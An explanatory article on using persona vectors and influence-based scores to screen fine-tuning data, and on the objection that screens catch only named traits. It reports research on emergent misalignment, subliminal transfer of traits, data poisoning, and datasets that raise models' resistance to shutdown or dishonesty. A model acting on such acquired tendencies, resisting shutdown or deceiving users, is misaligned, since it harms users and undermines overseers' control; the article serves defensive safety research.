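# Screening training data with persona vectors, and the objection that it finds only the traits someone has named

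## How persona vectors are used to screen training data

A persona vector is a direction in the internal activity of a large language model (LLM) that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make up facts. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues named these directions in 2025, in research from the AI company Anthropic's Fellows Program. Developers can monitor the vectors during a conversation, or add and subtract them to change how a model behaves. They can also use the vectors to screen training data, by scoring each example before training and dropping those that would push the model towards an unwanted trait. The main objection to this screening is that it covers only the traits for which someone has built a vector.

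### Activations, fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). An activation is a vector, so researchers can add activations, average them, or measure how far one lies along a given direction. Researchers who use persona vectors assume that a trait corresponds, at least roughly, to one such direction.

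Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to teach a task or a manner of answering, but it can change much more than they intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of selected questions outside coding, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or praising Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning rose to about 50%.

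This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of flawed data. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the user in the training data openly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the perceived intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. In another experiment, they had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned a model on the sequences. Emergent misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the test questions had a format close to that of the training data. Some of the numbers had ugly associations, such as 666 and 911, but a person checking the file would have little else to go on. This is why a method that measures what a piece of data does inside the model is appealing.

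### From a trait's name to a vector

Extracting a persona vector requires only the name of a trait and a short description of it. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an explanatory article from DeepLearning.AI, uses the trait "evil" as its example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, writes pairs of system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). One prompt in each pair calls for the trait, such as "You are an evil AI", and the other calls for its opposite, such as "You are a helpful AI". Claude also writes forty neutral questions whose answers could show the trait, such as one asking the model how animals should be treated.

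The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), the original pipeline uses five pairs of prompts, sets aside half the questions for testing, and collects ten responses for each combination of prompt and question. An LLM judge rates how strongly each response shows the trait, and the pipeline discards responses that don't match their prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the recipe to altruism, has GPT-4.1-mini rate responses from 0 to 100 and keeps a pair only if the altruistic response scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

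For each remaining response, the researchers average the activations at a given layer over all the response's tokens. The persona vector is the mean of these averages for the responses that show the trait, minus the mean for those that do not. Both sets are in the same language and answer the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share and leaves the trait. Each layer has its own vector, and the researchers pick one that works well. In the original study, they chose layer 20 for one model and layer 16 for the other.

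To check that a vector produces the trait it is named after, the researchers add it to the model's activations while the model writes, a technique called steering. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that a model steered with the "evil" vector began to talk about unethical acts, one steered with the sycophancy vector flattered the user, and one steered with the hallucination vector made up information. Most of the work concerned those three traits, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

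The choice of questions affects what ends up in the vector. Kocielnik and colleagues built a risk-seeking vector with a simplified version of the pipeline that used no judge and twelve fixed questions, originally written to probe the "Big Five" personality traits. Three of the questions concerned planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks, and the risk-seeking persona could hardly answer them without sounding disorganised. When the researchers steered with the vector, the model rated itself higher on every personality scale they measured. They attribute this mixing of other traits with risk-seeking to their fixed questions, since the original pipeline generates new questions for each trait.

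A second result from the same experiments is harder to dismiss. Kocielnik and colleagues compared five ways of building a vector from a description of a personality, including the simplified persona vector, on four open models. Steering with these vectors clearly shifted the models' answers to questionnaires in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. Steering did not clearly shift the models' behavior in any of 40 tests using two games where they had to choose how much risk to take. The experiment covers only one trait and uses a simplified method, so it does not refute the original work. But it leaves open how closely a direction extracted from how a model talks corresponds to how it acts.

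### The projection difference

Once a vector exists, scoring a training example takes one further measurement. A typical example consists of a prompt x and a response y that the model is to learn. The researchers give the same prompt to the model before fine-tuning and record the response it produces by itself, y′. They run both responses through the model and note the activation for each at the chosen layer, a(x, y) and a(x, y′). With v for the persona vector, the projection difference is

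v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The score measures how much further the training response lies along the persona vector than the response the model would have given on its own.

This example uses three dimensions, though real activations have far more. Let the sycophancy vector be v = (1, 0, 0), so that the first number measures sycophancy. The training response has the activation (3, 1, 0) and the model's own response has (1, 1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0, 0), and the score is the dot product of this difference with v, which is 2. Training on this response would therefore pull the model towards sycophancy. A negative score would mean a pull the other way. A difference along either of the other two axes would add nothing to the score, which is the basis of the objection to the method.

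Subtracting the model's own response accounts for how the model already answers. If the model's own response had also been (3, 1, 0), the training response would be just as sycophantic as before, but training on it would teach the model little. The projection difference would then be 0. Without the subtraction, the score v · a(x, y) is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Subtraction also removes much of the prompt's effect. For example, a question about a violent crime may produce unusual activations whatever the answer, and these appear for both responses.

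Projection difference requires the model to write an answer to every prompt in the dataset. A shortcut called Vector Filter leaves out the subtraction. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Concept Influence*. In their tests of sycophancy on the Qwen model, projection difference was the best of all the methods on two of four datasets. They suggest that the model was somewhat sycophantic from the start, with a score of about 5%, so it helped to single out the examples that would make it more so.

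### Tests on two open models

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anyone can download the weights of both models, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network.

The first test screened whole datasets. The researchers generated datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination in a model trained on them. Some did so indirectly. For example, a set of grade-school math problems with wrong solutions produced all three traits. The researchers computed each dataset's projection difference, then fine-tuned the model on the dataset and had a judge score its answers for the trait. The further a dataset's responses lay along a persona vector, the more of that trait the model showed after training. Anthropic reports that the technique "does a good job" of predicting which datasets induce which traits.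 However, the researchers had designed these datasets to induce the traits, so the differences between them were probably larger than a developer would see in practice.

A more realistic test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. The researchers scored samples from it and built three training sets for each trait: one with high projection differences, one with low projection differences, and one chosen at random for comparison. They then fine-tuned a model on each set. Training on high-scoring samples produced more of the trait than training on random ones, while training on low-scoring samples typically produced less.

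To check whether the high-scoring set was simply full of openly sycophantic or malicious answers, which any competent reader would have thrown out, the team repeated the test after an LLM had removed the samples that explicitly showed the trait. The pattern held. This is the most important result for screening, because it shows that the vector carries information beyond what the LLM filter had used. The paper's wording, quoted in VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, is cautious: the method "surfaces problematic samples that may evade LLM-based detection".

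Two kinds of sample stood out among those that neither people nor the LLM judge would readily have flagged. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and samples in which a model answered an underspecified question, one without enough information for a proper answer, promoted hallucination. Both links make sense in hindsight, because a roleplay partner tells the user what they want to hear and a model that answers an incomplete question has to fill in the gaps. But a reviewer told to look for flattery or false statements could easily miss both kinds of sample.

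### Projection difference as an approximation to influence functions

The LMSYS test showed that the scores work without explaining why they should. Kowal and colleagues supply a partial explanation by deriving the formula from influence functions, a technique from classical statistics for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example z counted for slightly more: how the weights would move, and how a behaviour φ would change as a result. The estimate is

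−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on the example, which determines how the example moves the weights. The vector ∇φ describes how the behaviour changes with the weights, and the Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss. For a language model the Hessian is enormous, and even approximating it takes a lot of computation.

Usually φ is the model's performance on one test answer. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the strength of a concept, v · a, and call the result Concept Influence. Here v may be a persona vector or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to break activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Three simplifications of Concept Influence lead to the projection difference.

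1. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring curvature. The score becomes vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation on the training example. The matrix M records how a weight change learned on the training text carries over to activations on the test text.
2. They replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves v · g.
3. They replace g with a(x, y) − a(x, y′), on the grounds that a large gradient goes with a large gap between the training response and what the model now produces.

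The last step is an informal argument and gives at most a proportionality. The second step seems to lose the most, since M is the only term that connects the training text to the test text. Without M, the formula cannot represent whether a lesson learned from arithmetic carries over to a conversation about ethics.

The experiments fit that reading. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, which contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to GSM8K math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic it had become. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, the evil score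 rose from near 1% to around 10%.

For the evil trait on Qwen, projection difference outperformed ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On the mathematics mistakes, projection difference was less reliable than the influence-based methods, and Vector Filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. Concept Influence, which keeps the Hessian and M, outperformed influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute are therefore weakest when harmless-looking data from one field changes behaviour in another, which is also what makes emergent misalignment hard to catch by reading the data.

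It is, however, much faster. The four methods took the following times to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian, which the last two also need.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

Kowal and colleagues point out that the two low-compute methods also have the advantage that they need only the model from before fine-tuning. In these experiments, the gradient-based methods took their test answers from a model that had already been fine-tuned.

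The low-compute scores worked well on ordinary data. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, a human-written dataset, about 2–3% of which is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Projection difference gave comparable results.

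### From ranking data to removing it

Ranking makes sense only if harmful examples differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores and found that harmful examples do differ in this way. Fine-tuning on a dataset containing only bad career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Scores computed on one model worked best for filtering that model's data. This supports measuring each response against what the particular model would have said, although Paulo and colleagues did not test persona vectors.

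Other results are less encouraging about removing a trait by deleting the highest-scoring examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which gave a misalignment rate of 18.72%. They then removed half of the mixture using a probe, a direction in activation space that separates responses with a behaviour from those without it, and the rate fell to 2.65%. Random removal lowered it to 13.94%, and filtering with an LLM that read the documents lowered it to zero. When the bad data is openly bad, a vector's only advantage over careful reading may be that it takes less compute.

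Rosser and Lee then tested ordinary fine-tuning data and broad habits, such as presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid. For nearly every behaviour, removing the top 10% of examples worked no better than removing examples at random, whichever method chose them. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. They suspect that earlier stages of training had already taught most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any chat data will bring out. Their finding does not contradict the LMSYS test, in which the researchers trained on the extremes of a ranking. A developer usually deletes a small share of a large dataset instead, and the remaining data may teach the same thing.

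Another team (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had a similar difficulty in *Alignment Forecasting*. Their method has an AI agent read the data and predict a given failure. When they deleted the rows the agent flagged in UltraChat, a real post-training dataset, the model usually answered multiple-choice questions better but showed little visible improvement in open conversation.

In every test of projection difference described here, the researchers chose the trait before scoring the data. They found even the roleplay samples through an existing sycophancy vector, which those samples activated. For traits chosen beforehand, the method can rank data by its likely effect before any training. It is most reliable when the data resembles the situations in which the trait would show.

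## The objection: a trait that nobody names is not measured

Developers can compute a projection difference only for a trait that already has a vector. The objection to screening with persona vectors starts from this limit:

1. Projection difference measures how much further a training response lies along one chosen vector than the model's own response.
2. A difference at right angles to that vector scores zero, however large it is.
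3. Training on some data changes a model in directions for which nobody has built a vector, and such a change can be harmful.
4. Low scores on every available vector therefore show, at most, that the data will not teach the listed traits.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) state the general form of this worry in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They write that nothing marks such data as risky and that the space of possible side effects is "too large to check". They discuss fine-tuning in general, but list persona vectors among the methods for screening data before training.

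### What a score of zero means

The claim about right angles follows from the formula. If the training response differs from the model's own response by (0, 5, 0), its dot product with the sycophancy vector v = (1, 0, 0) is 0. A difference of (2, 0, 0) scores 2, although it is less than half as large. If the second axis stood for contempt towards foreigners, training on the first response would push the model strongly towards contempt, but the sycophancy score would still be 0. A vector for the third axis would also give a score of 0. However many vectors a developer has, any difference at right angles to all of them scores 0 on all of them, and real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many such differences.

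The vector for a named trait can sometimes detect an unnamed one, because the directions of two traits are rarely at exact right angles. Let v be the sycophancy vector, let u be the direction of an unnamed trait, and let θ be the angle between them, with both vectors of length 1. Data that differs from the model's own responses by a distance s along u scores s cos θ on sycophancy. With v = (1, 0, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a difference of 5 along u is (3, 4, 0), which scores 3. The developer would still flag the data, but for the wrong reason, as sycophantic.

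Overlap can also make the score misleading. With u = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the same distance gives a score of −3, and a developer who keeps the lowest-scoring examples would keep these first. The overlap may also be too small to notice. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.016 of zero. Character traits are not random directions, and cruelty presumably overlaps a good deal with evil, so finding out how much a list of vectors covers requires measuring real traits.

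Chen and colleagues, who developed persona vectors, do not say that their list of traits is complete. Anthropic says the method works in principle for any trait, "given only a definition of what the trait means". Chen and colleagues leave open how many dimensions the space of all personas has, and whether it has a natural basis, a set of directions from which all the others could be built. A developer who had such a basis could screen along every direction in it, rather than only for the traits someone thought to define.

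Defining a trait is sometimes not enough to extract a vector for it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil responses when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there were none to contrast with its other responses. They had to extract the vector from a fine-tuned variant and transfer it to the original.

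### The case for preventing misalignment by screening

Persona vectors fit well into the optimistic argument that developers can prevent misalignment by screening training data, because bad traits come from that data. The podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) describes a proposal of this kind in an interview with Owain Evans, a co-author of the persona vectors paper. People suggest ensuring that a model is safe by filtering out whatever looks dangerous and training only on innocent data. Qureshi doubts that this is foolproof, and Evans agrees.

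Some evidence supports the premise that traits come from data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much text about AI the training data contained. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The weak point is the premise that developers can screen the data, which can be read in two ways. Persona vectors make it plausible that a developer can build a screen for any trait someone names. The conclusion needs a screen that covers every harmful trait, including those nobody has named, but being able to screen for any named trait does not make that possible. Similarly, a doctor who can order a test for any known disease has no test for a disease that nobody has described. The argument therefore supports only the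 weaker conclusion that screening can reduce the risk from the traits developers screen for.

Screening also assumes that the data exists before training begins. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then became misaligned in ways unrelated to code. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and is scored on them, so there is no finished set of responses to screen in advance.

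### Data with effects that few people would list

The objection's practical importance depends on its third step, that training produces harmful changes nobody has a vector for. Emergent misalignment is the obvious example, since it surprised researchers. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. His team also ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, and the respondents did not expect it.

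But emergent misalignment supports the objection less than it seems to. The surprise was that training on insecure code could make a model broadly malicious. Malice is among the first traits anyone would list, and "evil" was one of the three main traits in the persona vectors research. Claude Opus 4.7 is a similar case of a familiar trait with an unexpected source. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset of business skills used in its training turned out to increase dishonesty after deployment.

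*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues, gives a better example. As Ye and colleagues describe it, training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. A developer checking a file of bird names would have little reason to build a vector for a nineteenth-century persona. The persona might overlap with hallucination, since a model that gets the year wrong states a falsehood, but the developer could not count on that. Training on a different dataset in the same work produced a pro-Israel slant.

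Evans's team also trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. Evans explains to Qureshi that each fact fits many people, but together they fit only Adolf Hitler. The trained model gave its name as Hitler and expressed Hitler's political views, although the team had kept politics out of the data. An "evil" vector already exists, but projection difference scores each answer separately, so it would catch this data only if an answer praising Wagner already lay a little further along that vector than the model's usual answer about music.

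Researchers built these few examples by hand. Ye and colleagues automated the search and found 6,575 small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that read like ordinary training data but produce one of eight chosen behaviours in models trained on them. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

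They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behaviour each would produce from the list of eight. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, which the team discovered only after the study. In the study, 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist being shut down, whatever behaviour the search had aimed for. The team could see this because resistance to shutdown was one of its eight tests, but it would have missed a behaviour it wasn't testing for.

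The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again. The datasets came from a deliberate search, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data has such effects. Still, they show that people who read the data carefully often cannot predict its effects, even when given the possible answers.

### Subliminal learning

These examples mix two problems: the text of the data may give no sign of its effect, and nobody may have thought of the effect. Persona vectors can help with the first because they measure activations instead of wording, but they cannot help with the second unless the effect overlaps with a named trait. Subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, shows the difference.

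In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not in a strict number format, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Preferences for other animals and for trees were also passed on, as were preferences taught through code or written-out mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment, even when the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned.

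LLM classifiers could not reliably detect the trait in the data, and the researchers found no sign of it when they inspected many examples themselves. The signal seems to be specific to the model, since training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. One limitation, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, is that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and more complex ones need further study.

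Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that much of this transfer happens along a single direction. They computed a vector for the teacher by taking a model's average activation under a prompt such as "You love cats" and subtracting its average activation under a neutral prompt, which is nearly how persona vectors are computed. As they fine-tuned a student on the teacher's numbers, the shift in its activations aligned more and more closely with this vector. For a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

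The direction also affected behaviour. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Resetting the trained student's activations along its learned direction to their original values removed more than half of its new preference. The vector helped predict which traits would transfer. Of 16 animals tested on Qwen, steering could not produce a preference for four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and students did not acquire those preferences from the numbers.

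This suggests that projection could catch a subliminal trait once someone has named it. A developer worried about owls could build an owl vector and score the number sequences against it. The numbers probably contain a measurable signal, because Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with such a vector made it better at predicting the numbers its own teacher had written. They also found that the training gradients on those numbers, averaged over about a thousand prompts, had a small but consistent component along the vector. So a score for the whole dataset might work even if the signal in a single example were too weak.

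The single direction does not account for the whole effect, and in these experiments subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights. The developer would also have to think of testing for owls, and nothing in the number file suggests owls rather than dolphins or a trait unrelated to animals.

Another result from the same work supports the objection more directly. Blank and colleagues steered some teachers with random vectors, which represent no particular trait, and students trained on the resulting data learned those vectors too. Training can therefore move a model along a direction nobody has named, and a random direction will be nearly at right angles to every persona vector. But these students acquired no recognisable trait, so a large unmeasured change is not necessarily harmful.

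### Other methods that need a named target

The objection also applies to behavioural tests after training, because someone has to think of the right question. Evans's team mixed seafood recipes containing a poisonous ingredient into a larger set of normal recipes. The trained model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly but, as Evans tells Qureshi, suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A tester could have been looking for misalignment and still missed it if no test question mentioned the sea.

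Influence functions also depend on a named trait, because their formula requires someone to choose the behaviour φ before tracing it to the data. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods work when the behaviour is known, using three models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Olmo-3-7B) and three target animals for each. Teacher models that preferred the target animal wrote number sequences. The researchers scored each sequence by comparing its training gradient with the gradient on questions answered with that animal, so they needed the animal's name to make the comparison. They also took the gradients from a model that already had the preference.

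The results varied by model and animal. With dogs as the target on Qwen, the best method was EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, and the 30% of sequences it ranked highest produced as strong a preference as the full dataset. With elephants on the same model, the ranking separated harmful from harmless sequences much less clearly. Scoring whole sequences worked poorly on Llama and hardly at all on Olmo, except for dogs. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the effect of EK-FAC's ranking was statistically indistinguishable from zero. EK-FAC was more consistent when the researchers scored individual tokens and excluded those from training, but they could not explain why it worked in some cases and not in others.

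Weckbecker and colleagues mention that the data could also be projected onto the learned steering vector, as in persona vector screening, which would take less compute, but they did not test this. The strongest signal for individual tokens came from divergence tokens, the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. To find them, the researchers needed extra teachers that preferred other animals, which they say may be unrealistic when an attacker has planted the data and nobody knows what the attacker wants.

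## The first reply: name many traits and rely on their overlap

The simplest reply to the objection is to name many more traits. Extracting a persona vector takes only a trait's name and description, and a language model can write both, so a developer could build hundreds of vectors with little human work. Scoring data against the extra vectors adds almost no computing time. Most of the time goes into running each response through the model, and after that, each additional vector takes one more dot product.

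The list would not have to be complete, because traits overlap. A developer with vectors for cruelty, contempt and dishonesty may not need one for every other unpleasant trait. The reply therefore depends on the factual claim that the harmful changes training produces lie mostly within the space that the named traits span.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a list of about this size. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, from gamer and editor to oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered 240 questions in every role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that fitted each role to get a vector for that role.

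They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, they again found few main dimensions. This is encouraging for the reply because it shows that hundreds of named characters differ in only a few main ways.

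The first of these directions was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and leviathans were at the other. The model's ordinary character was close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues define the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of this default character minus the average of the role vectors. The axis is attractive for screening because it does not require a name for the new character. Data that pulls a model towards any strange persona, even the nineteenth-century one produced by outdated bird names, might show up as movement away from the default. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that fine-tuning that made models misaligned also suppressed features associated with assistant identity, refusal and empathetic language.

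But distance from the default character is not a measure of harm. Lu and colleagues put Qwen into a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles lay about equally far away, so a screen based on the axis would treat them alike, yet the model complied more often as the demon. The screen could also miss a change that leaves the model sounding like an assistant, such as a habit of recommending one company's products. Lu and colleagues suggest tracking how training data moves a model through this space in future work, but nobody appears to have published a test of the axis as a screen for training data.

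### How much of a shift a list can capture

The small number of components shows that the listed roles resemble one another. Other traits may still lie outside those components, because principal component analysis can only find directions in which the listed roles differ. Lu and colleagues call their list "likely incomplete" and suspect that it misses some dimensions of persona. On 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, the components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the responses rather than the model's character, but it could still include many traits that no listed role expresses.

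Some arithmetic shows how much the reply needs from overlap. Suppose a developer has 240 fully independent trait vectors, and each activation consists of 3,584 numbers, as in some models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Take a shift of length 1 in a random direction. Its squared components along 3,584 perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each is 1/3,584 on average. The 240 vectors span 240 of these dimensions and capture, on average,

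240 / 3,584 ≈ 0.067

or about 7% of the shift's squared length. Capturing half of it would take 1,792 independent traits. Overlap within the list makes this worse, since overlapping vectors span fewer dimensions: 240 traits that reduced to 19 directions would capture about 0.5%. The reply can work only if the shifts that training produces are far from random and fall where the named traits are.

There is good evidence that the shifts fine-tuning causes in a model's activations are far from random. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models and recorded how their average activations moved. In each model, five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation. The analysis used only four datasets, which limits how many distinct directions could appear, but the movement was still much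 more concentrated than in matched random data.

They also built a monitor from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. At regular checkpoints during training, the monitor measured how far the model had moved along each trait and predicted its rate of misaligned answers. On three datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The same procedure missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

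This is the best evidence for the reply, because a monitor using a short list of traits detected the effects of datasets that were new to it. But the choice of traits mattered a great deal, and a developer needs some idea of what failure to expect in order to choose well. The monitor also had to be trained on examples of training runs that had already produced misalignment. When the researchers left the harmful-advice datasets and one on extreme sports out of the monitor's training, it missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints. Finally, the monitor examines a model during training, whereas a screen has to assess the data beforehand.

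That difference matters because the same data can move a model in different directions, depending on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that low-rank training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 models towards a "misalignment persona" direction. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, moved them slightly away from it, whether the code was insecure or secure. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the two kinds of run used identical data and starting weights. A projection difference would be the same for both, since developers compute it before training. In the smaller models that Nghiem and colleagues tested, both kinds of training moved the traits in nearly the same direction, so the reversal may depend on the model or on how the researchers built the persona direction.

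### A screening test with eight vectors

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested persona vectors on data that looks harmless but misaligns models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to state a single falsehood, for instance about Brexit or Pluto, using two versions of the data for each falsehood. For the "instructed" version, they told the model that wrote the data to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described to that model a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed both prompts before training. The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 falsehoods, apparently because the trained model still believed the truth while stating the opposite.

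For seven of the facts, the researchers scored both versions on evil, callousness, manipulativeness, machiavellianism, dishonesty, overconfidence, hallucination and sycophancy. Both scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching data that stated the true fact. Two text filters, the safety classifier Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge, flagged at most 2.25% of any of these datasets as harmful. Overlap worked here as the reply predicts, since vectors for familiar traits responded to data that the text filters mostly passed.

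The scores were much less useful for predicting which version would do more damage. Only the sycophancy score was clearly higher in the instructed version for all seven facts, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this reflected the instruction to comply rather than the coming misalignment. The scores had a similar problem with wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Within each subject, the dishonesty score rose as the answers became more wrong, but across all subjects its correlation with the misalignment that followed was only 0.05, compared with 0.78 for machiavellianism. A developer would not have known beforehand which of the two to trust. Subtracting the model's own responses might have removed some of the differences between subjects, but the researchers did not do this in the comparison.

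### False alarms

A longer list also flags more harmless data. Suppose each of 240 screens flags 1% of harmless samples, and the screens are independent. A harmless sample passes all of them with probability 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 0.09, so the screens would together flag about 91% of harmless samples. To keep the total at 1%, each screen could flag only about one harmless sample in 24,000, and would then miss all but the strongest effects.

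Overlap lowers the number of false alarms. If the 240 screens behaved like 19 independent ones, they would together flag about 17% of harmless samples. But overlap between the vectors also leaves more of the space unmeasured, so a developer has to assume the same amount of overlap when estimating coverage as when estimating false alarms.

Combining the scores helps more than applying each one separately. When Nghiem and colleagues used only an "evil" persona vector, their monitor missed just 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones. Using seven traits together cut the false-flag rate to 2.0%, because the monitor had learned which combinations of movements accompany misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, an LLM classifier that reads the text also removed problematic data more accurately when given forecasts of particular failures. Both improvements depend on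 knowing the failure, since for an unnamed trait the developer has neither labelled examples to learn from nor a failure to forecast.

### Traits that resist extraction

The reply also depends on every name on the list yielding a usable vector. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits came from clinical work, primary teaching, AI agent tasks and general personality. The researchers called a trait "intractable" if the model showed little of it before steering and steering barely increased it, or if they could not obtain the contrasting examples.

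Six of the 106 combinations of trait and model were intractable, not counting "evil" on gpt-oss-20b, which refused to produce the examples needed for the vector. The failures were few, but they were concentrated among bad clinical habits and traits close to harm, which matter most for a safety screen. Building a list may therefore be harder for a model that developers have trained hard to refuse. However, Zeng and colleagues judged vectors by whether they could steer the model, and a vector that steers poorly might still work for scoring data.

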